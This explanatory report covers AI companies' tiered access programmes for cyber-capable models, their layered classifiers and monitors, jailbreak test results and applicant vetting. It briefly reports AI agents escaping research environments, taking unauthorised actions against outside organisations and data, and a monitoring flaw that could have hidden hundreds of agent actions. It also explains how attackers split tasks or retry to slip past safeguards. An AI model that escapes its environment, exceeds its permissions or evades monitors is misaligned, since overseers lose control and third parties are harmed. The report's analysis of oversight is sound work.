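OpenAI says that meeting the new standards has brought great cost and delays to its frontier research. Safety work is also affected, because researchers who want to know whether Astra stays within scope have to run it with tools, and a pause on unsafe environments stops their experiments too. OpenAI limited this disruption by moving safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first. Independent testers also had less time to test unreleased models when Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations.

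Testing a model offline prevents it from attacking anyone on the real internet, but testers also learn less about how it would behave there, which is what the summer's incidents revealed. Simulations partly fill this gap, though models increasingly identify them as possible simulations.

Monitoring still looks justified. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and its agents found ways out of its research environments as late as September. An overhead of a fifth on the monitored computing is modest if the monitors catch even a few such cases early, but it is hard to know whether they do without figures for how many real violations they have caught and missed.

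Outsiders can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, and they can find a public record of the flaw in Brotli. They have to take the company's word for the training pauses, the encryption and the 20% figure, because these leave no evidence outside its data centres.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, which is more than most outside reviewers get. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses in the system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings may no longer apply, and they can't confirm that the expanded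 system works. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

The reviewers gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

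Disclosure laws do little to fill this gap. The governance framework that OpenAI wrote for Californian and European rules covers the models it releases. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessment to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The company could therefore have to disclose less about an internal model than about its released ones, even if the internal model is its most dangerous.

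## What do ordinary users get, and what is unlocked for a trusted defender?

The hospital engineer's account determines what a released model will do for her. In OpenAI's tests of requests to build an exploit as proof of a flaw, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

### The layers a request passes through

If she asks Astra for a file that would make a test copy of Ferry run a harmless command, the model may refuse. OpenAI trains Astra to decline whatever its safety policy rules out, partly through simulated agent tasks based on real customers' sessions. These tasks are meant to teach the model to avoid dangerous actions as well as dangerous answers.

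If the model starts to respond, system-level safeguards can still stop the answer. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner assesses what kind of threat the answer might pose and blocks it if the risk is too high. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers like those in its internal monitoring. When these detect a likely problem, the text stops appearing on the engineer's screen until a separate check clears or blocks it.

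These safeguards are stricter than the model's training. For users outside the trusted access programme, they also restrict large-scale vulnerability research by agents and building exploit chains, though the model might have agreed to do some of this work.

Another monitor, modelled on OpenAI's internal one, runs alongside the agent and checks for unauthorised action, such as copying sensitive data that the engineer never asked the model to touch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* explains that users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the flagged action, while a task run through the API (the interface for other companies' software) stops. Some API requests carry nothing that links them to earlier ones, so OpenAI can check each request but can't see the whole sequence or pause it automatically. The company acknowledges that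 harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

OpenAI also assesses accounts, because an attacker can split a job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions. Repeated attempts to build exploit chains can trigger a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, restrict it, ban it, or invite its owner to apply for trusted access.

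OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter refusal setting for accounts it considers higher risk. This setting rules out most of the dual-use work the standard policy allows, so two people with ordinary accounts may get different answers to the same question. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

Trusted users' activity is also subject to later review. By default, Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data, so that people can examine what the automated systems flag. Most of OpenAI's Daybreak Red customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data must instead keep encrypted logs in their own storage for 30 days, according to IT-Administrator's German report *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*. Automated systems check the logs, but OpenAI's staff never see the prompts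 or answers.

### Why removing one layer may change little

In August 2026 OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

Blue made so little difference because, according to OpenAI, it removed Sol's system-level safeguards but left its trained refusals in place. If so, Sol itself refused about 98% of these requests, leaving the classifiers very little to block. OpenAI's announcement didn't give the size of the set, but if it contained 200 requests, the gap between 1.5% and 2.0% would be a single request.

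The same change had a huge effect on less advanced work. The last column below divides the ordinary rate by the Blue rate to give a rough estimate of what share of the requests Sol was willing to complete got past the classifiers.

| Kind of request | Sol, ordinary access | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Share the classifiers let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit as proof of a flaw | 5% | 90% | About 6% |
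| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | About 12% |
| Advanced set | 1.5% | 2.0% | About 75% |

So the classifiers accounted for most of the blocking on exploit proofs, and the model's refusals for most of it on the advanced set. Astra shows a similar pattern. With Blue, its completion rate for red-teaming rose from 7.4% to 76.9%, but it fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced set.

The calculation assumes that Blue changes only the classifiers. That matches what OpenAI wrote about Sol in August, but Astra's system card says trusted access does not remove monitoring or permit the highest-risk kinds of help. Blue may therefore have become narrower by the time Astra was released, or the August description may have been too simple.

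To get from 2% to 95%, OpenAI had to train a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use tasks. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the advanced set, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading developers' models.

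These percentages measure how often a model responds. They don't measure whether its exploits work, and a high rate on the advanced set is not evidence of how many of the people asking deserve help.

### The same request in four configurations

OpenAI published three models' responses to one of its test requests, which asked for the complete code of a tool that would get past a computer's protections for saved logins. Sol refused both with ordinary safeguards and with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, although it was a Red model. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request.

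The request did not identify the computer's owner, and GPT-5.6-Cyber received no better evidence of good intent than Sol did. OpenAI relied on its approval of the customer, backed by monitoring and rules on permitted use.

It is harder to tell whether the hospital engineer's own request falls within Blue. Astra with Blue completed 92% of OpenAI's general test of exploit proofs. But with the same access, it refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, which uses known flaws in server programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. Ferry is also a server program, so an engineer with Blue might get her harmless demonstration, or she might be refused because the tier doesn't cover attacks over a network. If her team belonged to Daybreak Red and had GPT-6 Cyber, she could expect far fewer refusals.

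Red isn't better for every task. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. A maintainer who has to repair Ferry may care more about a clear report than a clever exploit. GPT-6 Cyber has an advantage when the source code is unavailable, finding 40.3% of the flaws in a test of web applications, compared with 32.0% for Astra. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue and that teams apply for Red if their work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming.

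Approval for a tier does not guarantee access to its newest model. At Astra's launch, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. In November, when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers, it extended Astra's test group within Blue and opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in Red. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* gives customers a single model name that points to the current specialised model. In September, that model was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

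Customers with reduced safeguards have to take over some of the protection. OpenAI advises them to run the model in a sandbox away from production systems and the open internet, specify which systems it may access, and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them. The engineer would therefore test on a copy of Ferry that can't reach the real patient records.

### One Anthropic model under two names

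When Anthropic enlarged Project Glasswing in June 2026, it was still looking for safeguards that would allow a general release of the model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber skills. These safeguards would have to be precise as well as strong, because a filter that blocks every mention of an exploit would be useless to a hospital engineer trying to defend the hospital's systems.

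Anthropic currently divides access between Fable and Mythos. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2's classifiers block high-risk work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and exploit generation. When the classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

If the engineer asks Fable to turn her Ferry crash into an exploit, she therefore still gets a reply, but it comes from Opus 4.8, which may explain the flaw or suggest a repair and may decline to write the exploit. This is less disruptive than getting no reply, especially if the classifier has misread an innocent question, but she loses the stronger model for the part of the task where she most needed it.

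Ordinary users can do plenty of defensive work without special approval. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists code review, patching known problems, sorting security alerts and looking for vulnerabilities in one's own source code. It warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation.

Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, through Claude Security. It scans code for flaws, watches for changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed the flaws it found. A scanner presumably gives users less control over the model than a chat window does, which would let Anthropic allow customers to use the model to find flaws but not to write exploits.

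Until October, Anthropic ran Glasswing separately from its Cyber Verification Program. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, reports that the original verification programme reduced safeguards for security teams on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models, but not on Mythos. The combined programme has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

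All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same models, including Mythos, but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. A small hospital's security team can therefore use Anthropic's strongest security model at the lowest tier, though with more restrictions than a professional red team would have. OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models they include, and only Red customers get the specialised ones.

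| Tier | Models | Work it opens up | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary account | General models, including GPT-6 Astra | Code review and patching | Exploit proofs nearly always refused or blocked |
| Daybreak Blue | General models | Finding flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches, most exploit proofs | Nearly all of the advanced set |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers at first | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation, authorised security testing | Highest-risk help; tests of critical systems need a separate group |
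| Anthropic, ordinary account | Fable, Opus and Sonnet | Code review, patching, finding flaws in one's own code | Penetration testing and exploit generation |
| Defense Access | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Offensive testing and exploit development |
| Red Team Access | The same | Penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development | 75 users; no tests of critical infrastructure |
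| Specialized Access | The same | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 users |

The boundary between Defense and Red Team Access is unclear. Defense covers "vulnerability triage and validation", and Red Team covers exploit development, but the surest way to validate the Ferry flaw is to develop an exploit for it. Validation probably includes a harmless demonstration on a test server but not a reliable tool that works against every version of Ferry. Much ordinary security work lies between these two examples, and the engineer will learn how much of it her tier covers by seeing what the classifiers block.

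The limits on user numbers apply to a whole organisation. On Anthropic's developer platform, a customer's administrators count towards the total. A Red Team customer that exceeds 75 users there loses special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Every tier covers only an organisation's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients.

### What stays blocked in every tier

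The later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits six things for everyone:

- destroying data or devices on a large scale
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious purpose

Some of these rules also affect honest testers. A hospital may want to know whether its image server would survive a flood of traffic, and security firms run such tests with permission. Anthropic evidently considers help with these tests too dangerous to offer even to organisations it trusts, so the hospital will need other tools. The rule on stated malice, by contrast, affects only attackers who admit their intent.

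Anthropic's programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a member who asks for help with dangerous biology faces the same limits as before. Members still run into mistaken blocks on permitted work, which Anthropic says it is trying to reduce.

OpenAI has been less specific than Anthropic about what no tier allows. Its system card mentions highest-risk categories that remain closed to trusted users, but doesn't list them the way Anthropic's help page does. For GPT-6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI added or strengthened checks that block high-risk assistance, monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation, and protections against stolen credentials. The credential protections matter a great deal in Red, because someone who takes over an approved account also gets its permissions.

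### Power stations and other industrial systems

Both companies put critical infrastructure behind an additional barrier. OpenAI used three catastrophe scenarios to design Astra's safeguards. One is the disruption of industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places like power stations and waterworks. The others are an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

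OpenAI and the industrial security company Dragos tested how OpenAI's protections for Red models handled increasingly dangerous requests, first to map a network, then to extract sensitive data, and finally to take unauthorised actions on the devices themselves. OpenAI then tightened its safeguards, but told customers that it was not aiming to block every such request, because that would hold up legitimate security work.

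The reason is clearest at the start of the series, where an engineer protecting a waterworks needs a list of every device on its network and an attacker wants the same list. A filter that stopped every attacker at this step would also stop nearly every engineer.

In a made-up example, a developer receives 10,000 requests about industrial equipment in a day, ten of them from attackers. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1% of legitimate requests will interrupt legitimate work about 100 times. If catching the tenth means wrongly stopping 10% of legitimate requests, the filter will interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times.

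A developer can also let some early requests through because an attacker needs to complete the later steps too. If an attack had five necessary steps and the safeguards independently stopped each one half the time, about 3% of attacks would get through all five on a single try. Real attackers can retry, or do a blocked step by hand, so the figure would be higher. But retrying produces the pattern of repeated attempts that OpenAI's account reviews look for. The approach is sensible as long as the safeguards are very strict on the last step, where someone tells a device to do something dangerous. OpenAI hasn't published a separate blocking rate for that step.

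Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Red for Critical Infrastructure group may run authorised tests on critical systems. Anthropic reserves such tests for Specialized Access, which is meant for teams working on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Operating a power station doesn't by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic says most operators need only Defense Access. They mainly have to find and repair weaknesses, and only a few need an AI model to attack a live control system. Those few are still bound by the ban on physical damage, so a tester could presumably use the model to show that an intruder could reach a circuit breaker, but not to damage the equipment behind it.

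### How often the safeguards get it wrong

Safeguards can fail by letting an attacker's request through or by blocking a defender's. OpenAI has published more about the first kind of failure. In its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests, compared with 8.5% for Astra.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests were written by attacking models to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Attempts are not independent,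 since a model that resists one trick will often resist a similar one, but a 91.5% refusal rate would still be poor protection on its own.

It isn't, because OpenAI ran those tests on the model alone, without classifiers. The company also attacked the full system. One part of that effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time just to run the model under attack. Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, but the search found new ones that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI says it has put countermeasures in place. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. These results are better evidence than the refusal rate, because an attacker has to get past all the layers together. But they can't show that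 no such jailbreak exists, and OpenAI thinks some probably do.

Anthropic provides the clearest recent figure on mistakes that affect defenders. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before, which would mean that most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless. But because the figure is only a relative fall, it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes, or how many dangerous requests now get through.

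OpenAI reports that Astra, with ordinary access, failed to complete 97.6% of exploit proofs. OpenAI intends most of these failures, but they also deny proofs to honest engineers without special access, which suggests how much the restrictions can hinder defenders.

The restrictions hurt defenders most in an emergency. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who says that Hugging Face's staff were unable to use the leading models while they responded to the July attack. Goller believes that Daybreak Blue solves this problem, but it can do so only for a team that already has access when the attack begins, since applying during an attack is impractical.

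## Who counts as a trusted defender, and how are they checked?

The hospital engineer therefore needs approval before an attack begins. In 2026, her chances of getting it depended on which company she asked and in which month. OpenAI began with identity checks and later added stricter tiers. Anthropic picked a short list of partners for its strongest model and didn't open applications to others until October.

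### How the circle widened

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes how the scheme considers who is asking as well as what they ask for, since defenders and attackers can make the same request. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. In April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI added further levels of access for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence.

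Anthropic's Project Glasswing started that same month with about 50 organisations, including eleven named partners such as Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. In June Anthropic added roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries, to cover industries such as power, water and healthcare, but did not name them. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list of countries that includes Britain, Canada, France, India and Japan.

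In the June post, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so two hundred organisations is a small number by comparison.

In August both companies tried to reach more defenders without giving them all direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a user who can write prompts can try to steer the model towards harm. A hospital that buys a repair tool built on Mythos 5 would receive suggested patches but could not ask the model for an exploit. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes OpenAI's similar plan to build its models into security companies' products.

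OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported more than 35 such products and services by 3 September, along with thousands of defenders who were direct members, in 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces". Since one company can have several workspaces, the number of organisations may be well below 2,000.

Anthropic opened its three-tier programme in October. The engineer could then apply for Mythos herself, but only at the lowest tier. Glasswing members were to move into the highest tier, Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member, according to Claims Journal. New applicants for that tier must show that they are authorised to test critical systems. Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing members for the importance of their software, and did not say in its announcement whether they would also have to meet this requirement.

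Each new model goes to a smaller group first, as GPT-6 Cyber did. OpenAI had earlier given GPT-5.6-Cyber to a group of trusted customers before releasing it in August. Blue members wait longer. OpenAI now says that Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so most Blue members can't yet get the 92% completion rate on exploit proofs that OpenAI measured for Astra with Blue.

### What the companies look for

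Anthropic said it chose Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure, Ferry's maintainers might qualify if enough hospitals used the program, but a single hospital would not. This makes sense when access is scarce, because a repair to widely used code protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at the 100 million figure, or list the security requirements it mentioned for partners.

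OpenAI names four factors: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It does not say how it weighs them. The last factor seems to favour a large security company over a hospital with two technicians. But OpenAI's $1 billion programme of subsidised access, training and support gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and others with few security staff.

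OpenAI says that paying more does not guarantee a place. Location may matter, since Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* claims that OpenAI is tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions. But Yubico sells security keys, so it has an interest in presenting the rules as strict, and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak lists no excluded countries.

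The October rules for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are much more specific. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a hospital's in-house team for several kinds of evidence:

- proof of an established security programme, such as a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty scheme (payments to outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year
- the team's name, leader and approximate size
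- professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report
- as a critical infrastructure operator, its listing in the sector's registry

A security firm may need only one proof, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with none of the accepted proofs must instead have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. If a hospital hires outside testers, the testing firm has to apply in its own name.

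Most of this evidence shows competence. That helps keep out beginners who might damage a live system by accident, but a skilled criminal could also have a certificate and a published discovery. The requirements also limit some people who would use the model well. An independent researcher with a long record of reported flaws can apply only for Defense Access, because Anthropic reserves the two higher tiers for organisations. OpenAI also accepts Red applications only from organisations, although it says a few individuals have access as exceptions.

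In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. A rejected applicant can now try again after seven days. Neither company's rules include acceptance figures, so outsiders can't tell whether mistaken rejections are rare.

### From application to daily use

If the engineer applies on her own for Daybreak Blue, she must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI first requires her to secure her account with at least two approved ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key. The key is a small device that proves to the website that she has it with her. It works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture anything a thief could reuse.

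OpenAI then disables password sign-in, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery, so that a thief can't bypass the key by attacking one of them. If the engineer loses both her recovery keys and her sign-in devices, she may never get the account back.

The next step is an identity check, which includes a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI may still refuse an applicant who completes every step. It also applied the hardware-key rule to existing individual members, and moved their deadline from 1 September to 1 October 2026. Members who don't comply go back to ordinary access.

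If the hospital applies as an organisation, it follows the process described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The hospital submits an application form, Persona, an identity-verification company, checks the business, and OpenAI then reviews whether the hospital is suitable. Approval covers particular models, users and workspaces. An administrator must then turn Daybreak on for the right people or projects, and anyone using Codex through ChatGPT must also switch it on before making a request. These steps keep the reduced safeguards away from employees who don't need them.

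For Red, the hospital must enforce single sign-on, which makes staff log in through the hospital's central system. When an engineer leaves, closing her hospital account should also end her access to Daybreak. By default, software that calls GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must connect from a network address on an approved list. A thief who copied the hospital's API key, the secret code that identifies its software to OpenAI, would also need to get onto an approved network.

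Anthropic's process is similar. Individuals show a photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though it warns that heavy demand is delaying Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

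An organisation applying for Defense Access must formally declare that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic also requires sign-in methods that resist phishing and no longer accepts long-lived keys. Red Team applicants must declare that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and limit outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software can check some of these declarations, and it keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply. Anthropic appears to rely on the applicant's word for background checks.

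Vetting also relies heavily on the applicant's word about targets. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's members agree to use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. But neither company describes a routine check of each target before work begins. If the engineer entered another hospital's address by mistake, catching the error would depend on the model's remaining safeguards and the monitoring.

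Security firms need separate approval from Anthropic for each service in which they use the model for clients. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients can't write prompts or see the raw output. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without this approval.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members can also lose access because of a developer's error. OpenAI apologised for an error that disrupted some members' access and invited them to reapply under its current rules, but did not promise to readmit them. A hospital that plans to rely on Daybreak in an emergency would be wise to have another tool ready.

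### Monitoring and confidential data

Both companies keep checking what members do after approval, which is a problem for customers with confidential information. The engineer's prompts may contain an unpatched flaw in Ferry and a map of the hospital's network. If the developer stores them, a thief who breaks into its systems could use them to attack the hospital. Some organisations have also promised patients or clients that outsiders will never hold their data.

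Anthropic prioritised monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept a 30-day retention policy. Anthropic has since introduced exemptions, which let organisations use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers store the records in cloud systems they control.

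OpenAI already offered some customers zero data retention, which means it discards their prompts and answers after processing them. For these customers, its automated checks could therefore examine only one interaction at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents Private Safety Processing as a way around this limit.

It relies on records in the customer's own storage, like the logs that most zero-retention Red customers must keep. In August OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the records on its own systems, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems compare related interactions and look for signs of misuse, or of an agent that keeps going after being told to stop. If they find something, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity, but not what anyone wrote. The customer sees the full alert and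 can share the evidence if it appeals.

The design greatly reduces what a curious employee could read, or an intruder could steal, from OpenAI's records. But it also means staff must decide whether to restrict an account based on little more than a label. A hospital might have to reveal its unpatched flaw to show that it did nothing wrong, and a dishonest customer would share nothing. OpenAI's August post included no figures for how much misuse the system catches or how often it raises false alarms.

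### Governments as customers

OpenAI says that NATO's Communications and Information Agency uses its cyber models to help protect the alliance's networks, and has processed up to 300 billion tokens in a month. OpenAI has also given access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA also received Anthropic's Mythos.

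A public agency is easy to identify, but sending its data abroad may carry more risk. The Indian Express reports that CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, has received Mythos and uses it only in small, controlled experiments. An unnamed senior official told the newspaper that the agency was wary of exposing large amounts of sensitive data to a model on servers it has limited direct control over. CERT-In had also recently disclosed that AI agents, which according to the newspaper belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' data.

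Storage under the customer's control would only partly meet this concern, because the model still has to process the data on somebody else's computers. CERT-In's caution also has a drawback, because a model given only a small sample of a system may miss an exploit chain that runs through several parts of it. The agency could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, but that model would probably be weaker.

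Governments are also hard to classify as defenders, since many attack other countries' networks as well as protecting their own. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If that is accurate, Anthropic's restrictions allow at least one government it has chosen to work with to use Mythos for attacks.

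### What the checks can establish

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and selfie | The applicant is a real, traceable person | Whether she is honest or acting for someone else |
| Business registration | The organisation legally exists | Whether it is a front |
| Certificates and published discoveries | The team has the skills | What the team will do with them |
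| Hardware key or single sign-on | Someone with the right key or login started the session | Whether malware has since taken over her computer |
| Approved network address | The request came through the organisation's network | Who on that network sent it |
| Promise to test only authorised systems | The member has accepted the rule | Whether a particular test is authorised |

Together, these checks are good at confirming who holds an account and fairly good at keeping other people out of it, but they can't establish what the holder intends. OpenAI tells applicants that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards.

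Identity checks can still deter misuse, because a criminal who has shown his passport knows that the police could trace an attack back to him. They will deter state-sponsored hackers less than ordinary criminals, since a government can supply its hackers with a registered company and protect them from arrest.

The number of dishonest users grows with the size of the programme. If one approved user in a thousand were dishonest (an invented rate), a programme with 5,000 users would contain about five such people, and one with 200,000 would contain about 200. Anthropic hopes to eventually serve hundreds of thousands of defenders, which depends on monitoring that can find the few bad users among them.

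Even an honest member's account can be taken over. A hardware key protects sign-in, but malware that later takes control of the member's laptop may be able to send requests in their name from their usual network. Replacing API keys every week limits how long a stolen one works, but an attacker with access to a model that can build a browser exploit in less than two days could still finish one before the key is replaced.

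### The reported breach of Mythos Preview

The best-known report of unauthorised access to a restricted model involves a contractor, not a dishonest member or a stolen member account. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, and says it came through a contractor's environment. According to Fortune (2026), one person in the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it had used it continuously since the release and still had access when Bloomberg published.

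In its April statements, Anthropic did not confirm the group's access, which had been credibly reported in the press. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

If the report is right, Anthropic would have needed tighter limits on what its contractors could access and a faster way to notice that people outside the programme were using the model. Bloomberg reported that the group had been using it for about two weeks. Stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have helped, because the group never applied.

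## What have defenders achieved with this access?

Approved defenders have used restricted models to find thousands of flaws, and software makers have fixed some of them. Most of the large totals are counts of flaws found rather than fixed, and come from the companies that supply the models. A much smaller result is better documented. On 5 September 2026, CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to computer security incidents, announced six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers.

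### Six flaws in a router

CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) describes how the team used GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it received through an OpenAI programme for government agencies. The researchers built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines and chose which parts of the software to search. An AI agent set up and restored the machines, compared software versions, analysed the compiled code and wrote scripts to test suspected flaws.

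The team accepted a flaw only after confirming it on a real RouterOS system, running control tests and repeating the result on a clean machine. A researcher then judged how much harm the flaw could do. According to the team, the models greatly sped up the search, but the most laborious parts were still preparing the laboratory, choosing directions and ruling out false conclusions. CERT Polska sells neither the model nor the router, and few of the other results come with such a full account of how they were confirmed.

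However, attackers had been breaking into routers since at least 2 September, the day before MikroTik released its fixes. They combined two of the six flaws to take full control of routers whose remote login service was open to the internet. In July, ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, had relayed a warning from organisations it consulted that attackers would probably have exploits before fixes came out.

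The team had not reported one of those two flaws before the fixes appeared. CERT Polska's later technical analysis, *MikroTrick* (2026), explains that the researchers compared the old and new versions of RouterOS and saw a fix for a problem they had not reported. They matched it with logs that router owners had posted online and identified the flaw within an hour. OpenAI credits its models with helping to identify all six flaws. Even if the models helped identify this one, the attackers had found it first and MikroTik had already fixed it.

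CERT Polska confirmed that the patches stop the attacks it observed. The number of routers they protected is less clear. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026) cites a scan by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors the internet for exposed systems. The scan found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with a reachable login service on 5 September, but didn't check which were vulnerable. MikroTik said that most configurations were not at risk. Installing the patch doesn't reliably remove an intruder who is already inside. The patched version looks for some known traces of a break-in, but CERT Polska warned that a router without them may still be compromised.

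### What the EU's agencies found

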